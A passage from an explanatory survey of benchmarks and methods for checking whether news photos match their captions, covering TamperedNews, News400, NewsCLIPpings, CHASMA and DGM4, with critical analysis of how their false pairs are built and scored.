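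Tahmasebi and colleagues built a third test set from MMG-NewsPhoto, an existing collection of 3,000 news photos for which people had recorded the city, country and continent of each scene. They took 200 pairs of photo and place name from it and applied the distance rules to make false pairs. Every true name in this set has a verified connection to its photo, but the set covers only places.

Newer datasets filter photos automatically instead. *The Coherence Trap* (2025) pools more than 2.1 million captioned news photos and keeps only those in which one program detects a face and another finds a person's name in the text. This excludes photos without a visible face, such as one of a parliament building, though the face may still belong to a bystander rather than the person named. It then alters both the picture and the text. *Beyond Artificial Misalignment* (2025) argues for changing both because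 forgers in practice keep picture and text consistent, while datasets that alter only one leave a contradiction that is easy to detect.

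## Scoring whether the people, places and events in an article match its photo

Müller-Budack and colleagues published TamperedNews together with a system that scores how well the people, places and events named in an article match its photo. For each one, the system fetches pictures from the web and measures how closely the news photo resembles them. The system is not trained on examples of true and false articles, but it can check only names that it can link to a Wikidata entry. It gives a score but no verdict, and the researchers offer it as an aid to people who assess news.

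### Comparing the photo with pictures from the web

The program searches Google Images and Bing Images for each linked name. It keeps up to ten pictures from each search engine, plus any from Wikidata, which usually has only one. Fetching twenty per search engine made almost no difference.

Pretrained neural networks then turn the pictures into embeddings. For people, one network detects the faces and another, FaceNet, embeds them so that faces of the same person lie close together. For places, the embedding comes from a network trained to estimate where a photo was taken. For events, the 2020 system used a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, such as a beach or a conference centre. In 2021 the researchers replaced it with one that recognises types of newsworthy event, such as elections and epidemics.

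A search for David Cameron also brings up the people standing next to him. The program therefore groups the faces it found, merging similar groups until every pair has a similarity below 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. It treats the largest group as the person it searched for and averages that group's embeddings into one reference vector. This works badly for little-known people, whom the system sometimes confused with others with similar names.

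Let $V$ be the faces in the news photo and $P$ the people named in the article. With $F_v$ for the embedding of a face and $\hat F_p$ for a person's reference vector, the person similarity is

$$\text{CMPS} = \max_{v \in V,\; p \in P} \cos(F_v, \hat F_p).$$

For places and events, the program skips the grouping step, because genuine pictures of a country can look nothing like one another. It compares the news photo with every reference picture, keeps the highest similarity for each name, and then takes the highest value over all names. Using the maximum worked slightly better than using a high quantile, such as the value that only a tenth of the pictures exceed, although Müller-Budack and colleagues had expected the quantile to cope better with irrelevant search results. For outdoor photos and nearby replacement places, the maximum gave an AUC of 0.77, against 0.73 for that quantile. The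 researchers suppose this is because an irrelevant picture seldom resembles the news photo.

### Why one match is enough

An article usually names more people than its photo shows. To see how this affects the score, suppose the article about the Brussels news conference named Obama, Cameron and the Scottish politician Alex Salmond, but its photo showed only Obama and Cameron. The cosines below are invented. The last three columns hold replacements of the same gender and citizenship.

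| Face in the photo | Obama | Cameron | Salmond | Tom Hanks | Andy Murray | Ewan McGregor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (Obama) | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Right (Cameron) | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The person similarity is 0.82 for the original names and 0.31 for the replacements. The mean of the six original values is only about 0.39, because each face can match at most one name, and it would fall further with every person the article mentioned who was not in the photo. A mean would therefore penalise honest articles for naming many people. Müller-Budack and colleagues chose the maximum for this reason, and argue that a single match can in theory be enough to make an article credible.

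The drawback is that the score can miss a false name when another name is correct. If only Cameron's name were replaced with Andy Murray's, the score would stay at 0.82, because Obama's name would still match his face. Testing on TamperedNews cannot reveal this weakness, because its altered versions replace every name of a given type.

The system's real output for the Brussels article has the same problem with places. It gave Obama 0.89 and Cameron 0.87. Among the places, the UK scored 0.76, Brussels 0.63 and Scotland 0.57. The article's place score is therefore the UK's 0.76, although the news conference was in Brussels, and replacing only Brussels with a poorer match would not have changed that score.

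Articles with many names are also more likely to get a high score by chance, because the program keeps only the highest similarity it finds. The German articles in News400 that mention any places mention almost nine on average. With about 21 reference pictures per place, the program picks the highest of up to 185 similarities.

### Comparing the scene with the article's nouns

For the general scene, the program needs no web pictures. A network estimates the probability $\rho(s)$ that the photo shows each of the 365 kinds of scene. The program also has word embeddings for the names of the scenes and for every noun $c$ in the article. The context similarity is

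$$\text{CMCS} = \max_{c \in C} \sum_{s \in S} \rho(s)\, \cos(s, c).$$

In an invented example, the network assigns a photo probabilities of 0.7 for conference center, 0.2 for auditorium and 0.1 for street. The noun "conference" has cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with these scene names, so its sum, weighted by probability, is 0.56 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.68. The noun "minister" has similarities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so its sum is 0.35. If the article contained only these two nouns, its score would be 0.68, the higher of the two sums.

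If the photo instead showed a football match, the network might label it a stadium with probability 0.9 and a locker room with probability 0.1. If "conference" has a cosine of 0.2 with both labels, its sum is 0.20. But an article that accused Cameron of scoring an own goal would also contain the noun "goal". If "goal" has a cosine of 0.5 with "stadium" and 0.3 with "locker room", the metaphor would raise the score to 0.48. The English articles contain about 121 nouns each, so there are many chances for a noun to match the photo by accident.

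### Two ways of testing the scores

In the test that Müller-Budack and colleagues call document verification, the program scores an article's photo against the original names and against one altered set. Verification accuracy is the share of articles for which the original set scores higher, and guessing gives 0.5. The program can compare two versions of the same story, while a reader normally has only one.

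The other test, collection retrieval, comes closer to searching a news archive for suspicious articles. The program ranks all the original and altered versions together by their scores. The researchers report the AUC and also the average precision at a given recall level, which is the share of the wanted articles that the search has to find. To look for altered articles, the ranking starts with the lowest score. If the $j$-th altered article stands at position $r_j$, and the search has to find $n$ of them, then

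$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{j}{r_j}.$$

Suppose a ranking of eight articles has four altered ones, at positions 1, 3, 4 and 6. Reaching 50% recall means finding two of them, and the average precision up to that point is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. At full recall, it is about 0.77.

These are the 2020 results for TamperedNews. The strictest rule keeps replacements closest to the originals by requiring a person of the same gender and citizenship, a place 25 to 200 km away, an event of the same class, or a photo from the 5% that look most similar.

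| What the system compares | Articles | Accuracy, random swap | Accuracy, strictest rule | AUC, random swap | AUC, strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15,323 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Places, outdoor photos | 12,780 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Places, indoor photos | 17,437 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Events | 7,554 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| General scene | 36,217 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

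The stricter rules hardly affect the scores for people because face recognition does not depend on gender or citizenship. Places are harder to match, especially in indoor photos, which contain few geographical clues.

Results vary widely around these averages, depending on the type of place or event. In the 2021 version, the AUC for tourist attractions fell only from 0.94 with random swaps to 0.88 with nearby ones, while for mountain ranges it fell from 0.94 to 0.62. For disasters it fell only from 0.93 to 0.91, but for football cups it fell from 0.93 to 0.49, which is no better than chance. The event network can distinguish football from an earthquake, but players on a pitch look much the same in every cup.

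### What the selection of articles does to the scores

All the scores in the table come from the half of the articles whose original names got the highest scores from the system being tested. This selection improves the results of even a useless system. Suppose a program gave each article two random scores between 0 and 1, one for its original names and one for the altered names. Over all articles, the original names would score higher half the time. Among articles whose original score is above 0.5, that score averages 0.75, so it would be higher than the altered score three times out of four, for an accuracy of 0.75.

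The effect on the real system is probably smaller, because both scores depend on the same photo and tend to rise and fall together. Even so, after the selection, chance alone could produce values close to the 0.76 for outdoor places, the 0.75 for events and the 0.74 for scenes. The 0.93 for people is far above that and must largely reflect real recognition.

For events, Müller-Budack and colleagues also report results on all 15,467 articles that name one. On its best 7,734 articles, the 2021 system's accuracy was 0.92 against random replacements and 0.75 against events of the same class. On all the articles, it was 0.70 and 0.59. Its accuracy on the other half must therefore have been about 0.48 and 0.43, no better than guessing.

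The selection distorts the search for altered articles even more. It removes every original article with a low score, so only altered ones can be at the bottom of the ranking. As a result, average precision at 25% recall on TamperedNews was 100% in every test, even for indoor places, where the system is weakest. On News400, where people chose the articles, the same measure was 66% for outdoor photos with nearby replacements.

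### Articles whose photo shows none of the names

News400 avoids the circular selection because the researchers tested only articles whose photo, according to the annotators, showed a named person (116 articles), place (69) or event (31). Under the strictest rules, the 2020 system's accuracy on these articles was 0.93 for people, 0.81 for places in outdoor photos and 0.65 for events, or 20 right out of 31. Coin flips would get at least 20 right about 7% of the time. The better event network of 2021 raised the event score to 23 out of 31.

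The annotators found no such match in nearly two thirds of the articles that name people and more than four fifths of those that name events. Müller-Budack and colleagues still label the versions with replaced names "tampered", but for these articles the label means only that a program edited the text. Replacing the name of somebody who is not in the photo removes no match, so even a perfect face recogniser could do no better than chance at picking the original.

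This limits the accuracy any program can achieve by recognising the named entities. A program that got every confirmed article right and guessed on the rest would score about 0.68 for people and 0.59 for events. The German proportions may not hold exactly for the English articles, but the 2021 system also scored 0.59 on all of TamperedNews when events were replaced with others of the same class. It scored 0.70 with random replacements, which is above the limit, because a photo can fit a type of event without showing the particular one. A photo of a football crowd fits the World Cup better than it fits an earthquake, whichever match it shows.

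The problem is worse in a news archive than the balanced test suggests. Honest articles with merely illustrative photos also get low scores, and they far outnumber altered articles in any established newspaper. An editor who checked the lowest-scoring articles would mostly find honest ones illustrated with stock photos or pictures of parliament buildings.

### Asking vision-language models about each name

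Tahmasebi and colleagues asked vision-language models about one name at a time. A typical prompt is "Is the location of London Bridge shown in the image?", followed by an instruction to answer yes or no. The program adds up the probabilities that the model gives to all spellings of "yes", does the same for "no", and takes the answer with the larger total. Because each name gets its own answer, a false name can no longer be missed just because another name is correct.

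The five models tested date from 2023 and 2024, have at most 13 billion parameters and received no training for the task. Far more capable models have since appeared, so the scores are weak evidence of what is possible today. The test data are the hand-annotated samples from TamperedNews, News400 and MMG-NewsPhoto.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. On the English sample, LLaVA 1.5 answered 68% of the questions about people correctly when the prompt asked whether the person was shown, but 29% when it asked whether the content of the image was consistent with the person. BLIP-2 ranged from 20% to 70% on events and often gave answers that were neither yes nor no, so the researchers dropped it. They chose the best prompt for each of the other models using results from one of the test sets, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. InstructBLIP scores 0.87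 on English events with its best prompt but 0.76 on the same data in the main results, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

For names that a model may not know, the program can add up to 20 reference pictures per name from the collection that Müller-Budack and colleagues gathered. It shows the news photo and a reference picture side by side, with colored borders to tell them apart, if the model accepts only one image, and as a series if the model accepts several. The program repeats the question for each reference picture and takes a majority vote.

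The table gives the accuracy on the English sample, first without and then with reference pictures.

| Model | People | Places | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.61 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
| Mantis | 0.63 → 0.84 | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.73 → 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.66 → 0.80 | 0.79 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.72 |

Reference pictures helped every model with people but made every model worse on places. Tahmasebi and colleagues point out that web pictures of a city may show a different spot from the one in the news photo, and that a search for Liverpool brings up the football club. The majority vote probably makes this worse, because it rejects the match if only one picture in twenty shows the right square, whereas the older system used the maximum and would have kept it. On events, the gains in English were small and InstructBLIP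 got worse, but in the German sample LLaVA rose from 0.57 to 0.85.

These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how often the right answer is "no", which the paper leaves unclear. In the English sample, the annotator marked 104 of 2,940 people, 123 of 2,419 places and 66 of 501 events as depicted. If the accuracies cover all these names, a program that always answered "no" would score 0.96 on people, 0.95 on places and 0.87 on events, beating every model in the table. Tahmasebi and colleagues also mention about 100 samples per type, so they may have used a smaller and more balanced selection, but they do not give its share of "no" answers.

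The results on place names alone raise a similar doubt. DeepSeek-VL did best, with 0.74 on cities, 0.52 on countries and 0.76 on continents. Mantis scored 0.11 on continents, far worse than guessing, most likely because it gave nearly the same answer every time and that answer was nearly always wrong.

The comparison with the older system, by Müller-Budack and colleagues, is safer because it uses the test of choosing between original and altered names, in which both answers are equally common. The similarity here is the model's probability of answering "yes". On the English sample, when events were replaced with others of the same class, LLaVA scored 0.94 and InstructBLIP 0.90, against 0.75 for the older system. When places were replaced with others 25 to 200 km away, InstructBLIP scored 0.87 and both LLaVA and the older system scored 0.80. When people were replaced with others of the same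 gender and citizenship, the older system still scored highest, at 0.93 against 0.79 and 0.78 for the other two.

The gain on events is too large to be chance in a sample of about 100 articles, and it recurs in the German sample, where LLaVA scored 0.92 against 0.74. Part of the gain may come from memorisation, because the English articles date from 2014 and the models were trained on large amounts of web data, which may have included the same photos with their captions. A model that has memorised a photo's caption can pick the right event without recognising anything in the picture.

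### Later work on the same question

Several later papers report higher scores on the hand-annotated samples, but three of them deserve no weight. The introduction to *ContextGuard-LVLM* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the paper's own results as "fabricated yet plausible". The other two misread the abbreviations LCt, LCo and LCn, which Tahmasebi and colleagues use to label their results for cities, countries and continents. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Contextual Verification for Enhanced Cross-Modal Entity Consistency* (2025) interprets them as tests of location consistency, comparison and novelty. *Entity-Aware Cross-Modal Fusion Network for Fine-Grained Entity Consistency Verification* (2026) interprets them as location consistency, comparative consistency and consistency with reference images, although the dataset has no reference images. Anyone who had run the tests would be very unlikely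 to make these mistakes.

A more credible 2026 paper, *UNMATCH* (Li, Xia and colleagues), addresses the weakness of the maximum. It splits the claim into words and the image into patches, and finds the best-matching patch for each word. It then records the average of these match scores and their lower quartile, the value below which the weakest quarter lies. A single word with no counterpart in the picture pulls down the lower quartile even when everything else fits. The method also matches patches to words in the same way, and repeats the comparison at coarser scales of the image. A small classifier combines the resulting 27 numbers with embeddings of the whole claim and the whole image.

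On 838 image-claim pairs from the fact-checking site Snopes, the method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on true and on false pairs) of 71%, about two points better than the strongest earlier method the researchers adapted for comparison. Because these are real cases, the result is more informative than a higher score on examples with replaced names, though the set also includes manipulated images. The program fetches no reference pictures, so it can recognise a face or a city only if the underlying model has already learned to connect it with the name.

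Other recent work changes what the model outputs or the question it answers. *MIC* (2026) trains a model to name the type of inconsistency, describe the part of the picture that reveals it and explain the conflict. *M4FC* (2025), a multilingual dataset of real fact-checking cases, includes a yes-or-no task on whether a proposed location is right for an image. *NewsRECON* (2026) searches a collection of news articles for those most likely to share a photo's place or event, without needing a proposed name first. A checker can then compare these candidates with the caption.

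## Building a benchmark by pairing real photos with the wrong captions

Benchmark makers can also leave every photo and caption as the newspaper printed them and change only which photo goes with which caption. The text reads naturally because nobody edited it, and the photo has no traces of forgery. The program that swaps the photos can again label the pairs automatically. The hard part is choosing which wrong photo to use. If it has nothing to do with the caption, the mismatch is easy to spot, and if it fits too well, the pair may not be wrong.

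### Random pairs

The simplest way to choose a wrong caption is at random. Jaiswal, Sabir and colleagues (2017), in *Multimedia Semantic Integrity Assessment Using Joint Embedding Of Images And Text*, built MAIM (Multimodal Information Manipulation) from 239,968 Flickr photos with one caption each. They gave half of the validation and test photos the captions of other photos. Their program learned from the unaltered training pairs how well a caption normally fits its photo, and flagged pairs that fitted unusually badly. Its F1 score on the altered pairs was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are altered with the share of altered pairs that the program flags.

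The same method scored 0.89 on Flickr30K and 0.94 on MS COCO, two collections whose captions describe what the picture shows. MAIM's captions, written by Flickr users, are looser, and one gives only the decade and the camera model. Moving that caption to another old snapshot creates no contradiction, so no program could detect the change. Most other random pairs are absurd. Jaiswal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photo of the half-size Eiffel Tower at a Las Vegas casino and a caption that places it in France, but random pairing would almost never produce an error that subtle.

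CLIP made random pairs of news photos and captions nearly useless as a test. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach took 40,000 captioned news photos and had CLIP choose between the true photo for each caption and four random ones. Without training for this task, it chose correctly for 97.39% of the captions, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Drawing the random photo from the same news topic barely makes the mismatch harder to detect. On pairs made this way, a detector built by Papadopoulos and colleagues reached 96.6% accuracy. Biamby, Luo and colleagues (2021) compared random and more closely matched photos in *Twitter-COMMs*, a dataset of 884,331 tweets about climate change, COVID-19 and military vehicles. Their detector's accuracy was about 92–94% when the false items had random photos, but about 75–80% when the false photo came from the tweet with the most similar text. Among tweets on military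 vehicles, accuracy was lowest when the photo came from the same narrow subtopic, such as drones.

### The source material and two safety rules

*NewsCLIPpings* (the 2021 paper by Luo and colleagues, and also the name of its dataset) searches for convincing photos instead of choosing them at random. It draws on VisualNews, a collection from four outlets that Papadopoulos and colleagues also used for swapping names in captions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visual News*, assembled the collection to train programs that write captions. They count 1,080,595 photos from 623,364 articles, and more than half of the photos come from the *Guardian*.

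The outlets caption their photos differently. Captions average 22.5 words in the *Guardian* and 14.2 at the BBC, and names make up 33% of the words in *Washington Post* captions but 18% in the *Guardian*'s. Luo and colleagues don't mention requiring a photo and its new caption to come from the same outlet. A detector could therefore in principle learn that one outlet's style of photo seldom goes with another's style of caption, which has nothing to do with whether the story is true.

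Luo and colleagues kept captions of 5 to 30 words with at least two named entities, which left 509,730 photo-caption pairs. To save time, they divided these into chunks of about 40,000 and searched for matches within each chunk. Each wrong photo is therefore the best of at most about 40,000 candidates, and someone searching the whole web could probably find a better match.

The method combines the photo from one true pair $(I_2, C_2)$ with the caption from another $(I_1, C_1)$ to make the false pair $(I_2, C_1)$. Two rules reduce the risk that the false pair is accidentally true. The true pairs must be at least 30 days apart, which rules out two photos of the same event on the same day. Their captions must also share no named entity, except when the method is looking for the same person.

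Without such rules, a low score is hard to interpret. Papadopoulos and colleagues also made training pairs by taking the most similar photo or caption in the same topic, but they describe neither a minimum gap in time nor a ban on shared names. Their detector scored 75.9% on these pairs and 84.3% on the NewsCLIPpings pairs that were matched by caption. The score may be lower because the false pairs are more convincing, or because more of the pairs labelled false are actually true.

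The ban on shared names also excludes a large part of real misinformation. NewsCLIPpings could not pair the photo of rubbish at Glastonbury in 2015 with a caption about Glastonbury in 2022, because the photo's original caption also names the festival. Such cases can get in only by accident. One printed example pairs a caption about a Pakistani army helicopter evacuating flood survivors with a photo of people wading through a flood elsewhere in Pakistan. Apparently "Pakistani" and "Pakistan" counted as different names.

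### Four ways to choose the wrong photo

Luo and colleagues modelled each of their four methods on a way in which people misuse photos.

The caption-to-photo method takes the photo whose CLIP embedding is closest to the caption's. The caption-to-caption method finds the other caption closest in meaning and takes its photo. Both are meant to imitate someone who needs a picture of a certain kind of subject and passes one off as showing something more specific.

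The same-person method looks for a photo of somebody named in the caption, but in a different setting. Among the photos of that person, it picks the one whose caption is least similar to the original caption. To make it more likely that the photo shows the right person, an object detector must find a person in it, and the caption must not mention the name only in passing, as in "Merkel's party". The similarity between the two scenes must also be below 0.9, so that the settings differ.

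The same-scene method picks the photo whose type of place is most similar to the original's, as measured by a network trained to recognise places. It uses only captions that name no person, because a portrait shows little of the place.

The table shows how the methods apply to two captions from the paper, one about the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant after the earthquake and tsunami in Japan, and one that mentions Angela Merkel and a parliament.

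| Method | Photo chosen for the Fukushima caption | Photo chosen for the Merkel caption |
|---|---|---|
| Caption to photo | flooding in New York | the governor of Tennessee addressing a General Assembly |
| Caption to caption | the president of a Japanese company | Ingeborg Berggreen-Merkel giving a speech |
| Same person | none, as the caption names nobody | Angela Merkel at a summit |
| Same scene | a highway in Chile wrecked by an earthquake | none, as the caption names a person |

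Each method matches a different part of the Fukushima caption. The New York photo matches "tsunami", the company president "Japan" and the Chilean highway "earthquake". None of them shows a power plant, so an attentive reader has reason to doubt all three. The Chilean highway is probably the most convincing, because readers are used to seeing general earthquake damage beside such stories. Berggreen-Merkel passes the ban on shared names because her full name differs from the chancellor's, but anyone who knows what Angela Merkel looks like would notice the error, which leaves the summit photo as the only one likely to fool most readers.

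### The filter against CLIP

In a first version of the dataset, the true photos tended to have a higher CLIP similarity to their captions than the wrong photos did, so a detector could have done fairly well with a simple threshold on that similarity. Luo and colleagues removed this advantage in two steps.

The first step changes which photo a method picks. Let $s_p$ be the CLIP similarity between the caption and its true photo, and $s_f$ the similarity between the caption and a candidate wrong photo. The program goes down the method's ranking and takes the first candidate with $s_f \ge s_p$. If no candidate qualifies, it takes the top-ranked one.

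Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true Fukushima photo has a CLIP score of 0.28. The same-scene method ranks three candidates by scene similarity, and their CLIP scores, from first to third, are 0.24, 0.29 and 0.31. The program takes the second because it is the highest-ranked candidate that scores above 0.28. If the scores were 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20, the program would take the first candidate, even though it scores 0.04 below the true photo.

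The second step discards captions so that CLIP chooses correctly exactly half the time. Among the captions whose wrong photo scored lower than the true one, the program removes those with the largest shortfall, $s_p - s_f$, until this group makes up exactly half of the dataset. For example, if the wrong photo matched or beat the true one for four captions out of ten and fell short for six, the program would drop the two with the largest shortfalls. CLIP, shown a caption with both photos, would then prefer the true photo for four of the remaining eight captions.

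That figure applies only to ViT-B/32, the CLIP model behind the filter, and only to a choice between two photos. Other models may find differences that this one misses, and a detector trained on such pairs can use more than the overall similarity. The filter also removes captions that fit their true photo much better than any substitute, which are often the most precise descriptions. The remaining captions therefore probably match their true photos more loosely than typical news captions do, which makes the test harder for a reason that has little to do with deception.

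### Using each caption twice

Every caption appears once with its own photo and once with the wrong one. A program that uses only the caption gets the same text with both labels, so it cannot do better than 50% accuracy.

*NepOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) shows what can happen without this precaution. The benchmark has 1,090 pairs, mainly in Nepali and mostly from fact-checking articles. It uses each photo twice, once with a true caption and once with a false one, but it doesn't reuse the captions. A model given only the captions reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true and false items) of 94.65%, as good as the best model that also used the photos. Much of the signal came from caption length and end punctuation. When Khatiwada retrained the models on captions without punctuation, the scores fell by about 21 points.

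Photos in NewsCLIPpings can repeat, except in the same-person set. A photo that suits many captions can appear in several false pairs, so the photo alone gives a slight hint that a pair is false. An image-only version of CLIP scored 54.7% on the caption-to-photo pairs and 52.9% on the merged set described below. In the small same-person set, Luo and colleagues balanced the photos as well, and the image-only model scored exactly 50%.

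The four methods produced very different amounts of data. The sizes below count true and false pairs together.

| Set | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption to photo | 453,128 | 47,248 | 47,288 |
| Caption to caption | 516,072 | 53,876 | 54,164 |
| Same person | 17,768 | 1,756 | 1,816 |
| Same scene | 124,860 | 13,588 | 13,636 |
| Merged | 71,072 | 7,024 | 7,264 |

The merged set has equal numbers of items from each method, and no photo or caption appears under more than one of them. It is exactly four times the size of the same-person set, which was the smallest and so limited how many items the other methods could contribute. Most later papers report results on the merged set. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) still uses it and calls NewsCLIPpings the largest benchmark for the task.

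### What models and people scored in 2021

Luo and colleagues trained a separate CLIP-based detector on each set. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the detectors that use the same version of CLIP as the filter.

| Set | All pairs | True pairs | False pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption to photo | 67.0 | 75.4 | 58.5 |
| Caption to caption | 69.4 | 74.1 | 64.7 |
| Same person | 61.0 | 61.8 | 60.2 |
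| Same scene | 68.2 | 78.4 | 58.1 |
| Merged | 60.2 | 70.1 | 50.4 |

On the merged set, the detector caught false pairs no more often than random guessing would. Using a larger CLIP model raised overall accuracy to 66.0%, and training on all the data at once raised it to 66.1%. Freezing a mid-sized CLIP model and training only a small classifier on top of it worked slightly better, at 67.3%, while fine-tuning the whole model gave only 61.6%. The merged set was probably too small to retrain a large model without losing useful features from its earlier training.

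VisualBERT mixes image and text more thoroughly than CLIP but was trained on far fewer examples. One version, trained on captions with all the names removed, came within two points of CLIP on the same-person set. That makes sense because those photos show the right person in the wrong setting. On the caption-to-photo set, where recognising people and places helps more, the same version scored only 54.1%.

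Later systems have surpassed these results. In 2023, Papadopoulos and colleagues reached 77.1% on the merged set with a larger CLIP and a different detector. In 2024, Lakara, Channing and colleagues reported 90.8% for *MAD-Sherlock*, a system in which copies of GPT-4o debate each pair using web search.

To compare CLIP with people, Luo and colleagues took 200 pairs from the merged set, half of them true, with equal numbers from each method. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged each pair without a search engine. On average they were right 65.6% of the time, while CLIP scored 66.5% on the same pairs. The workers recognised 96.2% of the true pairs but only 35.0% of the false ones.

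Part of this gap comes from the wording of the question. Workers were asked whether the image *could* belong to the caption, which encourages a "yes" whenever nothing rules it out. They answered "yes" to 96.2% of the true pairs and 65.0% of the false ones, or about 81% of all pairs. A stricter question would presumably have caught more false pairs but also raised more false alarms. Still, the test shows that most of the false pairs look acceptable to someone who isn't looking for mistakes.

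Workers were more accurate when they were familiar with the subject. They were right 76.0% of the time when they felt no need for a search engine, but only 58.9% of the time when they said one would make them more confident. They found the same-scene pairs easiest and the same-person pairs hardest.

### Pairs that nobody can judge from the photo

All five workers gave the wrong answer on 31 of the 100 false pairs. Luo and colleagues estimate that 67% of these 31 could be solved by someone who recognised the people or noticed other clues to the context. By that estimate, about ten pairs had nothing visibly wrong, so errors on them were unavoidable.

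The true number of unsolvable pairs is probably a little higher, because workers can say "no" to an unobjectionable pair by mistake. They did so for 3.8% of the true pairs. At that rate, and if they erred independently, about 18% of the unsolvable pairs would have received at least one mistaken "no", which would raise the estimate from ten to about twelve. If roughly one false pair in ten is unsolvable, a detector that uses only the photo and caption and gets everything else right would still score only about 95%. The estimate is rough because the sample had only 100 false pairs.

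While building the same-person set, Luo and colleagues noticed that some captions would suit almost any photo of the person, such as a bare mention that somebody gave a speech. They labelled a small sample of these "generic" captions by hand, trained a language model to recognise them, and removed the ones it found. Some pairs that are hard to disprove still got through. One caption describes Hillary Clinton speaking at a union conference in Las Vegas in May 2016, but the photo shows her speaking at Georgetown University in December 2014. Another describes the artist Ai Weiwei giving an interview in a Beijing hotel, but the photo shows him in Melbourne. Unless a sign or a logo is visible, the only way to prove such pairs wrong is to find out where the photos came from.

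It's also unclear whether pairs like these are misinformation. Newspapers routinely illustrate stories with file photos, and a reader who sees Clinton at a lectern isn't misled about anything important. Lakara and colleagues point to the same difficulty with an older photo of Donald Trump in coverage of the 2024 election. In NewsCLIPpings, "falsified" means only that a program paired the photo with a different caption. The human test doesn't settle whether the new pair would deceive anyone, because participants judged only whether the photo and caption could belong together.

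Outside evidence makes the task easier for people too. In *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking*, Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021) showed workers 100 pairs from the dataset together with related pictures and text from the web. The average worker was right about 80% of the time. The related pictures helped most often.

### CHASMA: news photos with false captions from Reddit

The captions in NewsCLIPpings are true, neutral sentences by journalists, while people who spread misinformation usually write something more pointed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that anyone deceiving on purpose would still have to supply captions to suit their own story. CHASMA (Crossmodal Hard Synthetic Misalignment), which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced along with *VERITE*, instead uses false captions that people wrote. It pairs news photos from VisualNews with captions from Fakeddit, a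 large collection of roughly labeled Reddit posts. Because the caption is supposed to be false, the result is closer to a miscaptioned image than to a mismatched pair.

For each photo $I$ with its true caption $C$, the program searches the collection $\mathcal{F}$ of about 400,000 misleading Reddit captions. It draws a random number $p$ between 0 and 1 and picks

$$C^{*} = \underset{C_j \in \mathcal{F}}{\operatorname{argmax}} \begin{cases} \cos(T_{C},\, T_{C_j}) & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \cos(V_{I},\, T_{C_j}) & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

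Here $V$ is the CLIP embedding of a photo, $T$ is that of a caption, and "argmax" means the caption with the highest value. On average, the program gives half of the photos the Reddit caption closest in meaning to the true caption, and the other half the Reddit caption that best fits the photo. In one example, a Reddit user jokingly put a caption about a demonstration under an illustration. CHASMA moves the caption to a photo of a real protest, where a reader could take it seriously.

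The search matched about 1.2 million photos to only 145,891 different Reddit captions, so each caption was used about eight times on average. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore also made a smaller version, CHASMA-D, which uses each false caption once and has an equal number of true pairs.

They checked a random sample of 100 of the generated false pairs by hand:

| Judgement | Share | Example |
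|---|---|---|
| Usable: photo and caption mislead together | 73% | |
| False claim with a merely decorative photo | 12% | |
| Accidentally true | 6% | firefighters near a fire, captioned "Firemen battling a blaze" |
| Unclear | 9% | a clickbait line about house prices with a loosely related photo |

With a sample of 100, the usable share could easily be nine points higher or lower, but it is still far above the share in the original Reddit posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues judged about 14% of 300 such posts usable. Another 45% were mostly manipulated images, and the rest were largely memes and visual jokes.

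The accidentally true pairs occur because the formula scores how well a pair fits, not whether it is true. The Reddit labels don't prevent them, since a caption that was misleading with its original picture can be accurate with a new one. The two safety rules of NewsCLIPpings would not have helped with "Firemen battling a blaze", which has no name or date to compare.

Adding CHASMA-D to the training data raised a detector's accuracy on the real cases in *VERITE* from 47.7% to 52.1%. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. But CHASMA lacks the main protection of NewsCLIPpings. All its true captions come from journalists and all its false ones from Reddit users, so writing style alone can reveal the label. A text-only detector was right 90.1% of the time on CHASMA's own test data, while the same kind of detector was right exactly 50% of the time on the caption-to-caption pairs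 of NewsCLIPpings.

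## Building a benchmark with edited photos and generated text

Mismatched pairs and swapped names leave the photo unchanged. Some benchmark makers also alter the photo, or use a model to generate the picture, the caption or a whole article. This lets them test detectors on manipulated images and on false text that reads more smoothly than a sentence with a swapped name. But editing programs and generators leave traces in the pixels or the phrasing, and a detector can learn to recognise those traces without checking whether the picture and the text mislead.

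### The four edits in DGM4

Shao, Wu and Liu (2023) built the DGM4 dataset in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*. They took captioned photos from VisualNews, kept those about people, and applied four kinds of edit.

| Edit | What the program does | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | puts a random celebrity's face in place of the largest face in the photo | 66,722 |
| Face attribute | keeps the person but reverses the expression, for example from a smile to anger | 56,411 |
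| Text swap | uses another caption that names the same person but has a very different meaning | 43,546 |
| Text attribute | replaces emotionally loaded words with words of the opposite sentiment | 18,588 |

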